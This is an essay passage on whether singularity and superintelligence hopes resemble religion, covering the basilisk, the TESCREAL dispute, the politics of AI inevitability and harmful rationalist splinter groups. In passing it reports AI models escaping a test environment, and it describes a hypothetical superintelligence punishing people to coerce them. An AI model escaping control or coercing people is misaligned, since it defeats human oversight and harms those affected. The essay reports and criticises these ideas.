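| Required works | The faithful keep God's law and endure | People build the machine and make it safe | Partial |

Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about death. Yudkowsky blamed the world's evils on "Murphy's Law, blind hate, negative-sum selfishness". Both describe a bad condition, but neither thinks people once had something better and lost it through their own fault, as in the Christian story of the fall. On their view, the past was worse, and human minds are slow rather than sinful, so they need better hardware rather than forgiveness.

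The hope for immortality fits the comparison with religion much better. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his dead father's papers in the hope that an AI could use them to recreate him. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reported that Altman has invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research. But Amodei expected AI to double the human lifespan to about 150 years, which would still leave people mortal.

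Of the religious parallels, the elect and the judgment fit worst. Yudkowsky rejected versions of the singularity in which a person's fate depended on talent or the right convictions. He thought such differences would no more affect the forces involved than they would affect "a tidal wave washing across a pond". Members might still feel chosen, as the few who understood what was coming, but that understanding wouldn't earn them a better place afterwards.

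One notorious exception came from Roko, the LessWrong commenter who had doubted that minds are maximisers. In 2010 he suggested that even a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't done enough to help create it. The threat would push people to build it sooner, which could save more lives. Readers called this idea the "basilisk". It is a fairly complete doctrine of judgment, with required works and a hell for people who don't do them. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years. He later explained that he hadn't accepted the argument but thought it irresponsible to spread such ideas. The ban made the idea famous, and outsiders came to treat it as a teaching of the community, though few members seem to have believed it.

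Required works are easier to judge by comparison with a real millenarian group. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, which Mabel Barltrop and three followers started in the English town of Bedford in 1919. Barltrop declared herself the daughter of God. Her followers campaigned for the bishops of England to open a sealed box of writings by an earlier prophet, Joanna Southcott, because they believed it held the secret of eternal peace. The society also sent thousands of people squares of linen that Barltrop had breathed on, to dip in their drinking water as a cure for all illness, and required only that they report back. The last member died in 2012, having waited most of her life for Jesus to return.

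The Panaceans and the Singularitarians both thought that people had to do something before the world could be put right. Nobody has a reason to think that opening a box would bring peace, whereas writing better AI programs does produce more capable machines. By 2026 some of these machines could prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for over a century. But the believers' evidence that such machines can bring peace is not much better than the Panaceans' evidence for the box.

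*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) adds a seventh feature, a period of upheaval that has to come before the new Eden. This fits Vinge's forecast that the human era would end, but not the views of people who regard the upheaval as an avoidable accident. Amodei's plans for pacing AI are an attempt to get the cures without the upheaval.

### What fits badly

Yudkowsky expected the comparison with religion, and his Ultratechnology principle was a rule against it. He insisted that the singularity is a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", and that anyone who really wanted Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. He was strict about this partly because he thought publicity would attract "a lot of loonies".

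Yet the same document offers "the true Utopia" and life without end under the heading of Apotheosis, which means turning someone into a god. He hoped that even selfish members would enjoy "upgrading everyone else to godhood". The rule is about how the event comes about, and Apotheosis is about how good the result might be, so a person can consistently expect paradise from an ordinary cause. But someone who follows the rule may still expect paradise because they want it.

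The use of probabilities also fits poorly with the comparison to religion. In Revelation, God is certain to win, but Alexander and Yudkowsky give only odds that humanity will survive. Odds can be meaningless if evidence never changes them, but Yudkowsky's have changed greatly since he was sure that a superintelligent mind would be good. A hostile critic might say that he still believes in a godlike machine and now expects disaster from it instead of salvation. Beth Singler, an anthropologist whose work Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the despair. She may be right about many people, but a theory that explains two opposite attitudes can't be tested until it makes some further prediction.

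Apocalypses do end terribly, but only for the wicked. Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which superintelligence kills everyone, including the people who worked for it. He thought dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. This scenario complicates both sides' arguments because it lacks the faithful survivors of an apocalypse, yet the willingness to die for a greater being is about the most religious idea in the document.

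The believers are open to dissent, and several earlier disputes depended on that openness. Hanson, who doubted the intelligence explosion, founded the blog where Yudkowsky argued for it. Yudkowsky wrote that his principles "surely are not articles of faith" and that nobody, himself included, had authority over other Singularitarians. In his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult*, he argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep resisting, so outsiders should ask how hard they resist. His ban on discussing the basilisk was a lapse by that standard. But religions have dissent too, and rabbis, for example, have recorded their disagreements for some 2,000 years.

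A better test is whether any result would show the believers to be wrong. Amodei's forecast passes, because he will have been wrong if most major diseases still have no cure in 2036. Altman's forecast in *The Intelligence Age* does not, because he predicted that the triumphs would come "eventually" and set no deadline for them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the religious label more as satire than as analysis. In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), he described a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that people now alive must either prevent it or make it benign. He was just as rude about "AItheists", who think that no computer could ever be truly intelligent. But holding those three beliefs doesn't make a group religious. A seismologist would be making the same kind of argument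 by telling a city that an earthquake is likely within decades, that it could kill thousands and that the council should strengthen its buildings. Floridi's substantive objection was that true AI, though logically possible, was utterly implausible, since nobody knew how to begin building it. That argument was reasonable in 2016 but is much weaker now.

### What the hope does for believers

Believers' own statements are the first evidence about whether the hope functions as a religion. According to TribLive, a reporter asked Kurzweil whether he considered AI his religion, and he eventually conceded that he did. He added that his thoughts about the future affected his attitude to being here and what he was doing.

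In 2000, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't show an abused child any evidence of powerful forces for good in the world. "But we care," he said, "and we're working to create the power." He wished that all unhappy people could know there was still hope. He also observed that people who imagine the most intelligent being they can start to "reshape" themselves in its image, as Christians try to imitate Christ. Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes a remark about God that suits this attitude, by the late atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine: "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future." Epstein also compares beliefs about AI with religious moral codes and threats of damnation.

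Geraci calls movements like this "authentic fakes", a term from the historian of religions David Chidester for a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious functions, such as creating a community or giving people a sense of something beyond themselves. Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky fit the religious part of that description well, but "fraudulent" is harsh, since both seem to have been sincere.

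It is much less clear how many other people the description fits. Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He also surveyed robot hobbyists, mainly through a website, and found that 30 percent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. But they did not necessarily believe what they read, and keen readers may have been more likely to answer. The National Catholic Reporter has observed that people in Silicon Valley describe AI in increasingly religious language. That is weak evidence by itself, because people also use religious terms, such as "miracle drug", without meaning them literally.

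A rival explanation is that a job can replace a congregation. The sociologist Carolyn Chen, who studied Silicon Valley workers for her book *Work Pray Code*, told Christianity Today that religious needs there hadn't disappeared but had been "displaced" into work. Some very devout people drifted away from their faith after taking jobs there. If so, AI researchers may get their sense of mission from having colleagues and a common task, as they might at a company that made accounting software.

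A wide enough definition would make the hope religious whatever the evidence. Chidester defines religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, which would also cover much of the debate about animal rights. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) uses "eschatology" for anyone's beliefs about where things are ultimately heading, and counts political optimism as an example. The hope is certainly an eschatology in that sense, as is nearly every political party's platform.

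### What would a resemblance prove?

Defenders reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Newton, for example, spent years on alchemy and biblical prophecy, but his law of gravitation still works.

They also point out that old dreams sometimes come true. People told stories about flying for thousands of years and gave their angels wings, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Kurzweil made a similar point when Congress invited him to speak in support of a bill to fund nanotechnology. "We didn't stay on the ground, we didn't stay on the planet," he said, and he thought people wouldn't accept the limits of biology either.

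Flight is a convenient example because people who choose it already know that it succeeded. Inventors also dreamed for centuries of perpetual motion, which is physically impossible. Alchemists were right that one metal could be turned into another, but wrong that this would make them rich. In 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to turn a minute quantity of bismuth into gold, at a cost far above the gold's value.

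The aircraft example also counts against the defenders. Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had thought their invention would make further wars practically impossible. Aircraft flew as designed, but both sides in the First World War used them to drop bombs. Flight is a good precedent for premise 1, that machines will do what people once thought they couldn't, but a bad one for the inference that a new power will end an old evil, which is the most religious part of the hope.

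Critics do better when they treat the resemblance to religion as a reason for suspicion instead of a refutation. People badly want to escape death, so they tend to believe arguments that they can, whether or not the arguments are sound. Bayes' theorem shows how much this should reduce the weight given to their belief. Suppose you think a promised cure has a 20 percent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learn that a well-informed person believes in it. If such people are four times as likely to believe in a cure that works as in one that doesn't, the odds become even, and the chance rises to 50 percent. But suppose this person longs for the cure, and would believe in it 90 percent of the time if it worked and 60 percent of the time if it didn't. The belief is then only 1.5 times as likely if the cure works, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the chance rises only to about 27 percent.

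So wishful thinking takes away most of the value of the believer's opinion as evidence, but it doesn't push the chance below the 20 percent you started with. The figures are invented, but the opinion would raise the chance under any figures that make belief even slightly more likely when the cure works. It is sensible to discount enthusiasm and ask for evidence that wishes can't affect, such as a computer-checked proof or a trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who got the drug. Believers now have plenty of such evidence in mathematics, a little in medicine and almost none about ending tyranny.

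Researchers have tested one form of this suspicion. In 2007 Kelly remarked that people seemed to predict the singularity for just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), checked this against 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. But more than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the person made the prediction, regardless of the decade. This looks more like a habit than a response to evidence, but it doesn't suggest that fear of death drove the predictions.

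Calling a forecast religious can also become a way to avoid checking it. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) discusses Elon Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036." Kahn first considered it as economics, then decided it was both a sales pitch and a religious vision, like the lion lying down with the lamb. He may be right about Musk's motives, but the prediction has a date and can be checked, and the good reasons to doubt it are economic. However many goods robots make, there will be only so many flats with a view of Central Park, and people will need some way to decide who gets them.

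### Becker's argument and its reviewers

The critique's best-known recent name comes from the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who attacked the "ideology of technological salvation" in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *Technological Salvation?* (2025), the theologian Ted Peters quotes Becker's summary of that ideology, which matches premise 4 almost word for word: "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest."

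Becker's main objection is that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war don't come from a lack of technology. "They're social problems, requiring social solutions," he writes. This is an objection to premise 2, and it doesn't depend on comparing AI with religion. It is more convincing about nuclear war than about global warming. Cheap solar panels and batteries have made it much easier to persuade people to give up coal, so technical and social solutions are less separate than he suggests.

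Many reviewers liked the book. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* presented it as unravelling a fantasy. Dave Karpf, in his *Book Review*, called it "a serious treatment of unserious ideas". He said he would happily give it to his students, but joked that he likes them too much to make them read the accelerationists themselves. However, students who read only the book can't tell whether it is fair to the accelerationists.

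In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), the science writer John Horgan praises Becker. Horgan was the invited sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil and thought the whole thing was a harmless joke. He changed his mind when some of the world's richest men took it up. He describes a clip in which Altman says that once superintelligence exists, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult", and replies that the data centres needed to build it are making the climate worse. This is a fair objection to waiting for a machine to solve a problem.

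However, Horgan was careless about science. He wrote that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, but drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have since kept many people with advanced melanoma alive for years. He also wrote in October 2025 that science's limits were "as evident as ever", but within about a year AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

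On the Effective Altruism Forum, *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA* was much less favorable. The reviewer had expected the "now familiar leftist critique" of effective altruists and rationalists, and found it. That describes Becker's politics but doesn't answer his argument, because if nuclear war is a political problem, it is one whatever the reader's party.

### What religious critics say

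Peters largely agrees with Becker, but thinks he lacks a doctrine of sin to explain why people keep harming themselves, a pattern Becker himself sees. Peters turns to Langdon Gilkey, a Protestant theologian who wrote in 1976 that the greatest threat to humanity was "concupiscence", an old word for grasping desire, rather than technology or the limits of nature. A technological culture, in Gilkey's account, makes this desire stronger. On this view, a superintelligence that obeyed us would mostly help us grasp for more.

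This can persuade readers who don't believe in God, because it amounts to the claim that many evils come from what people want rather than from what they don't know. That claim explains dictators fairly well, but it explains less about the fish farmers in Alexander's lake, who would ruin the water even if each wanted only an ordinary living.

The most official criticism has come from the Catholic Church. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, encouraged science and technology but warned against "substituting God for an artifact of human making", which it called idolatry. Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis that May, chose his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and he regards AI as part of another. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas*.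 According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo contrasts the Christian view with the "enhanced and almost disembodied humanity" that transhumanists want. Christians believe that God saved people by becoming human and sharing the weakness from which transhumanists want to save them.

Nathan Mladin of Theos, a British Christian think tank whose work Peters quotes, argues that transhumanists treat the body as a project for people to complete, while Christians expect to receive an immortal one as a gift. Geraci counts the new bodies among the closest parallels between the two stories. Mladin accepts that the goals are alike, but he doesn't think people can manufacture salvation. More bluntly, *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the conservative Catholic magazine *Crisis*, calls a wider group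 of Silicon Valley beliefs, which critics label TESCREAL, a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism".

The people the Pope was addressing have reacted in different ways. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reported that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican. The next day the New York Times published an article by Cade Metz about AI researchers in San Francisco who dismissed the Pope's warnings. *Building a machine God* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Metz talked to Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of a house where many founders and researchers of Anthropic and OpenAI used to gather. Nixon said he had met a generation of scientists who had shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. This is one man's impression, but it comes from inside the community and supports the claim about function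 better than most outsiders' comparisons do.

Much of the religious objection depends on faith. An atheist has no reason to accept that human weakness is valuable because God once shared it. The objection is also compatible with most of the forecasts made by believers in machine intelligence. A Catholic can hope for every cure that Amodei expects in the next ten years, and would only deny that a longer and healthier life is the salvation people need.

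## Whom does the hope serve, and what does it do to politics?

Political critics of the hope ask where the idea came from, who gains from it and what people neglect while they wait. They don't have to show that superintelligence is impossible, because even a correct forecast can do harm if believing it gives a few people too much power or leads everyone else to put up with evils they could end now.

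### One ideology with roots in eugenics?

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the word TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that figures such as Bostrom had ties to nearly all these movements, and that naming every movement each time had made the pair's draft paper unmanageable.

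In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build general AI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that they relied on the leading figures' own writings, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics.

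Gebru and Torres link the seven movements to eugenics through transhumanism. Early eugenicists tried to change whole populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so, sometimes by sterilising them. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. A second wave of eugenicists, which emerged in the 1990s, hoped to use genetic engineering and other new technology to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres think the seven movements inherited the first wave's prejudices as well as its aim.

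Some of their evidence is hard to dismiss. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, best known for a book on intelligence, class and race. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list a message in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, when he learned that someone was searching the archives.

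Racist ideas did circulate in the communities where this hope developed, but that doesn't explain why people build AI today. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was about machines that design machines, and it doesn't depend on any view about who should have children.

The ancestry matters less because Gebru's own best-known research points to a simpler cause of the harm that AI does. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Their makers were not trying to build general AI, and training on unrepresentative photographs is enough to produce errors like these.

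*The “TESCREAL” Bungle* appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. In it, Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, objects that the label lumps opponents together. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, but compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections.

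Torres told Religion News Service much the same thing, calling the quarrel a family dispute. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru conceded that the "REAL" part of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, "does not have to be transhumanist". This is a large concession, because transhumanism is what links the other beliefs to eugenics.

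Researchers could settle part of the argument by surveying a few thousand AI workers about each belief separately and checking whether people who hold one are much more likely to hold the rest. Evidence about famous people who belong to several movements can't show how common that is among ordinary members.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. In their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use. Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but there is no complete list of what a general AI might do. Their claim is too strong, since companies do test general systems for particular dangers, but the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in 2026 show how hard such testing is. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a clear purpose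 instead. Hassabis would also have liked to rely on such systems for longer.

### Who gains if superintelligence is inevitable?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that executives' predictions help to bring about what they predict. In his account, investors fund general AI because it seems near, and researchers follow the money. Governments then put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies. People stop asking whether anyone should build the machine and leave the decision to those already building it.

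He also finds the dates suspiciously convenient. Since the middle of the last century, forecasters have put human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is soon enough to justify investment but too distant for them to be held to account. Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in the predictions they collected. But academics with nothing to sell made similar predictions, so the pattern can help companies without being a deliberate strategy.

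Fisher and Severini make the argument more carefully in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They divide people who expect AI to transform society into a "strong" group, who think this is certain, and a "weak" group, who think it likely. Both groups disagree with sceptics about whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether past technological trends will continue. Knowing how today's AI works doesn't settle any of these questions.

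Fisher and Severini's oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini conclude that politicians should consult more kinds of expert. In 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives warned of extinction, the head of the United Nations treated their warning as a scientific conclusion. Yet the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the warning, attributed his own pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed".

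Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to get there first. A simple calculation shows how little belief this takes. Suppose that joining the race costs a company $100 billion and gives it an even chance of winning, and that the winner gains $10 trillion. If *p* is the chance that anyone can build the machine, the expected gain is

*p* × ½ × $10 trillion

This exceeds the cost whenever *p* is above 2 percent. Executives who thought superintelligence merely possible would therefore race almost as eagerly as those who thought it inevitable. Changing how people talk about AI would do little to stop them, but a government could make racing more expensive or the prize smaller. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company, which is the usual reason for governments to step in.

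O'Sullivan's best example of concentrated power is the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board, whose duty was to humanity, not investors, removed him because it didn't trust him to be candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit", which is a guess about hundreds of people's motives. But the events show that the people formally in charge could not use their authority. They also complicate the idea of a single ideology, because two of the directors who tried to restrain Altman had ties to effective altruism.

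In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) goes further and describes a "cult of AI" whose members now hold power. The main example is Elon Musk. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, partly on the claim that general AI was close, and the sale briefly made Musk the first trillionaire. He had earlier used his influence in government to cut lifesaving American foreign aid.

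Those facts about power are alarming whatever Musk believes. Maréchal also claims that the cult's final aim is to automate away human freedom and replace democracy with rule by the very rich. This attributes one purpose to people who disagree in public. When Musk attacked the aid programmes, he complained of waste and didn't say that AI would make them unnecessary. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to effective altruism, then paid to keep some similar programmes going. Even if both belong to the same cult, knowing that doesn't help much in predicting how they treat the poor.

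The 2026 calls to slow down also fit badly with the charge that AI's builders want everyone to think it can't be stopped, although Amodei still called a pause infeasible. O'Sullivan had asked for proof of safety before release and for international limits, and some of the companies' own proposals now resemble his. The remaining difference is who decides. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI, while the companies mostly want governments to enforce limits that the companies have helped design.

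### Does a promised solution excuse neglect?

People who expect a machine to solve a problem soon have less reason to work on it now. O'Sullivan argues that imaginary machines already distract politicians from harms they could deal with by ordinary means. For example, handheld devices direct workers in Amazon's warehouses and track their pace, and people in poor countries watch videos of child abuse to train filters.

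The clearest statement of the attitude he describes came from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, Schmidt said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. Altman's remark about climate change, which Horgan criticised, expressed a similar attitude.

Such remarks are harder to connect to what companies do. Google reported in 2024 that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 48 percent since 2019, largely because of its data centres and suppliers. But Schmidt no longer ran Google, and the company kept its target of net zero emissions by 2030. It might have built the data centres just to keep up with its rivals. O'Sullivan also cites emissions of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides by Musk's AI company in a largely Black part of Memphis. That harm is serious and present,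 but he quotes nobody who excuses it by pointing to future benefits.

O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed. He cites an American executive order that mentioned discrimination and workers' rights but reserved its strictest requirements for the largest AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, nearly a year before the essay appeared. Britain's AI Security Institute, another of his examples, does concentrate on extreme risks, but to show neglect he would need evidence that the government would otherwise have spent the money and attention on warehouse workers.

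Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. In experiments published in 2025, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against O'Sullivan's claim as it applies to the public. It provides little evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or about whether promises of cures make people complacent.

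Torres also worries that longtermists will sacrifice living people to unborn ones. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Both can be right, depending on the odds. Suppose one threat will certainly kill 80 million people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The second threat's expected deaths are 8 million, so someone who counts only the living should prioritize the first. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the second threat's expected loss rises to about a billion lives, and a longtermist should prioritize it instead.

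Once the chance of extinction is above 1 percent, however, the second threat takes priority even for people who count only those alive today. Alexander and Yudkowsky put the risk from AI far above that. Their priorities follow from their forecast, so a critic who wants to change them has to dispute the forecast.

In practice, effective altruists still fund work on present problems. GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health, much of it to prevent malaria. Brennan says that large funders in the movement keep a "portfolio" of causes, and compares them to apple pickers who take the easy fruit from many trees instead of stripping the biggest one. Rationalists were also among the first to warn about AI and to pay for research on making it safe.

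Defenders and critics sometimes view the same funding differently. Gebru complains that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Defenders see that as money for safety, since the investors hoped Anthropic would be more careful than its competitors, while critics say it put another company into the AI race. To judge whether the money made the world safer, we would have to know what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

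### The trouble with guessing motives

The warnings of 2026 show how easily people can find a motive for any behaviour. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that industrialists talk about an AI apocalypse to conceal reactionary aims. Andreessen suggested in 2023 that executives who warned about AI wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Wallens attacks the industry from the left and Andreessen invests in it, but both explain warnings by what the speaker stands to gain, and we cannot judge from that whether the danger is real.

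Researchers can measure who owns AI companies, how much those companies spend on lobbying, what they emit and which laws they oppose. These records are also the best way to test executives' motives. If executives publicly ask for regulation but privately lobby against it, their words deserve little trust. The effects of the hope itself are harder to measure. Pérez-Urbina, who studied the language of AI executives, declined to make claims about its effect on society because showing one would have required a different and much larger study.

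### High stakes and closed groups

Some of the best-documented harm has fallen on believers themselves. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, draws on interviews with ten people who had connections to such groups. Three of the groups did serious damage:

- The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Investigators and journalists have linked them to six violent deaths, including those of some members.
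- Leverage Research was an organisation that tried to work out a complete theory of the mind. Some of its teams questioned one another for hours on end, came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals.
- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, persuaded some followers that curing his depression was worth any cost to them, because of what he would then achieve for the world.

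Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs more than their leaders' tricks. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever an argument implies. The Zizians had spent years arguing for a version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which they should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of killing a witness seems to have known the group's central figure mainly from her blog.

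Very high stakes make this habit dangerous. Someone who thinks her work has one chance in a million of saving 8 billion people can calculate that it is worth 8,000 lives. Almost anything that might help her do it then seems justified, including a ten-hour conversation about her failings. One interviewee said that such beliefs make small things feel enormous, until a gunfight with the police seems no stranger than an argument over the washing-up.

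Brennan advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent.

High stakes alone did not ruin these groups. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist household whose members also thought they were helping to save the world. He told himself each morning that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, found a job and now donates to AI safety and global health.

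Brennan attributes the difference to contact with the outside world. Residents of Benton House learned to drive and looked for work, so they could tell whether they were succeeding. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly healthy, while the teams whose members spent their days analysing one another did worst. Leverage also gave many members their housing, work, friends and therapy, which made it hard to leave. Other rationalists sometimes added to members' isolation by making them defend Leverage at parties, which led them to attend fewer parties.

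The people most at risk were often poor, ill or cut off from their families. In his early essays, Yudkowsky had seemed to promise them a method of thinking that would solve their problems and a role in saving humanity. Many could not get jobs in AI safety, so they attached themselves to anyone who seemed to have a plan. Brennan wants the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting such a job, and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless.

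These groups are not typical. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen, some of which seem to have done no harm beyond spreading bad ideas, and describes the wider community as "remarkably functional". The commentator Ian Leslie notes that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. One interviewee suspected that rationalists go wrong no more often than other people, but have more interesting reasons when they do.

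Ten interviews can't test that, because Brennan chose people for their connection with these groups and the community has no list of members. To test it, someone would have to count similar groups in other circles of about the same size, such as the therapy and meditation communities of the San Francisco Bay Area, where long sessions of mutual analysis are also common.
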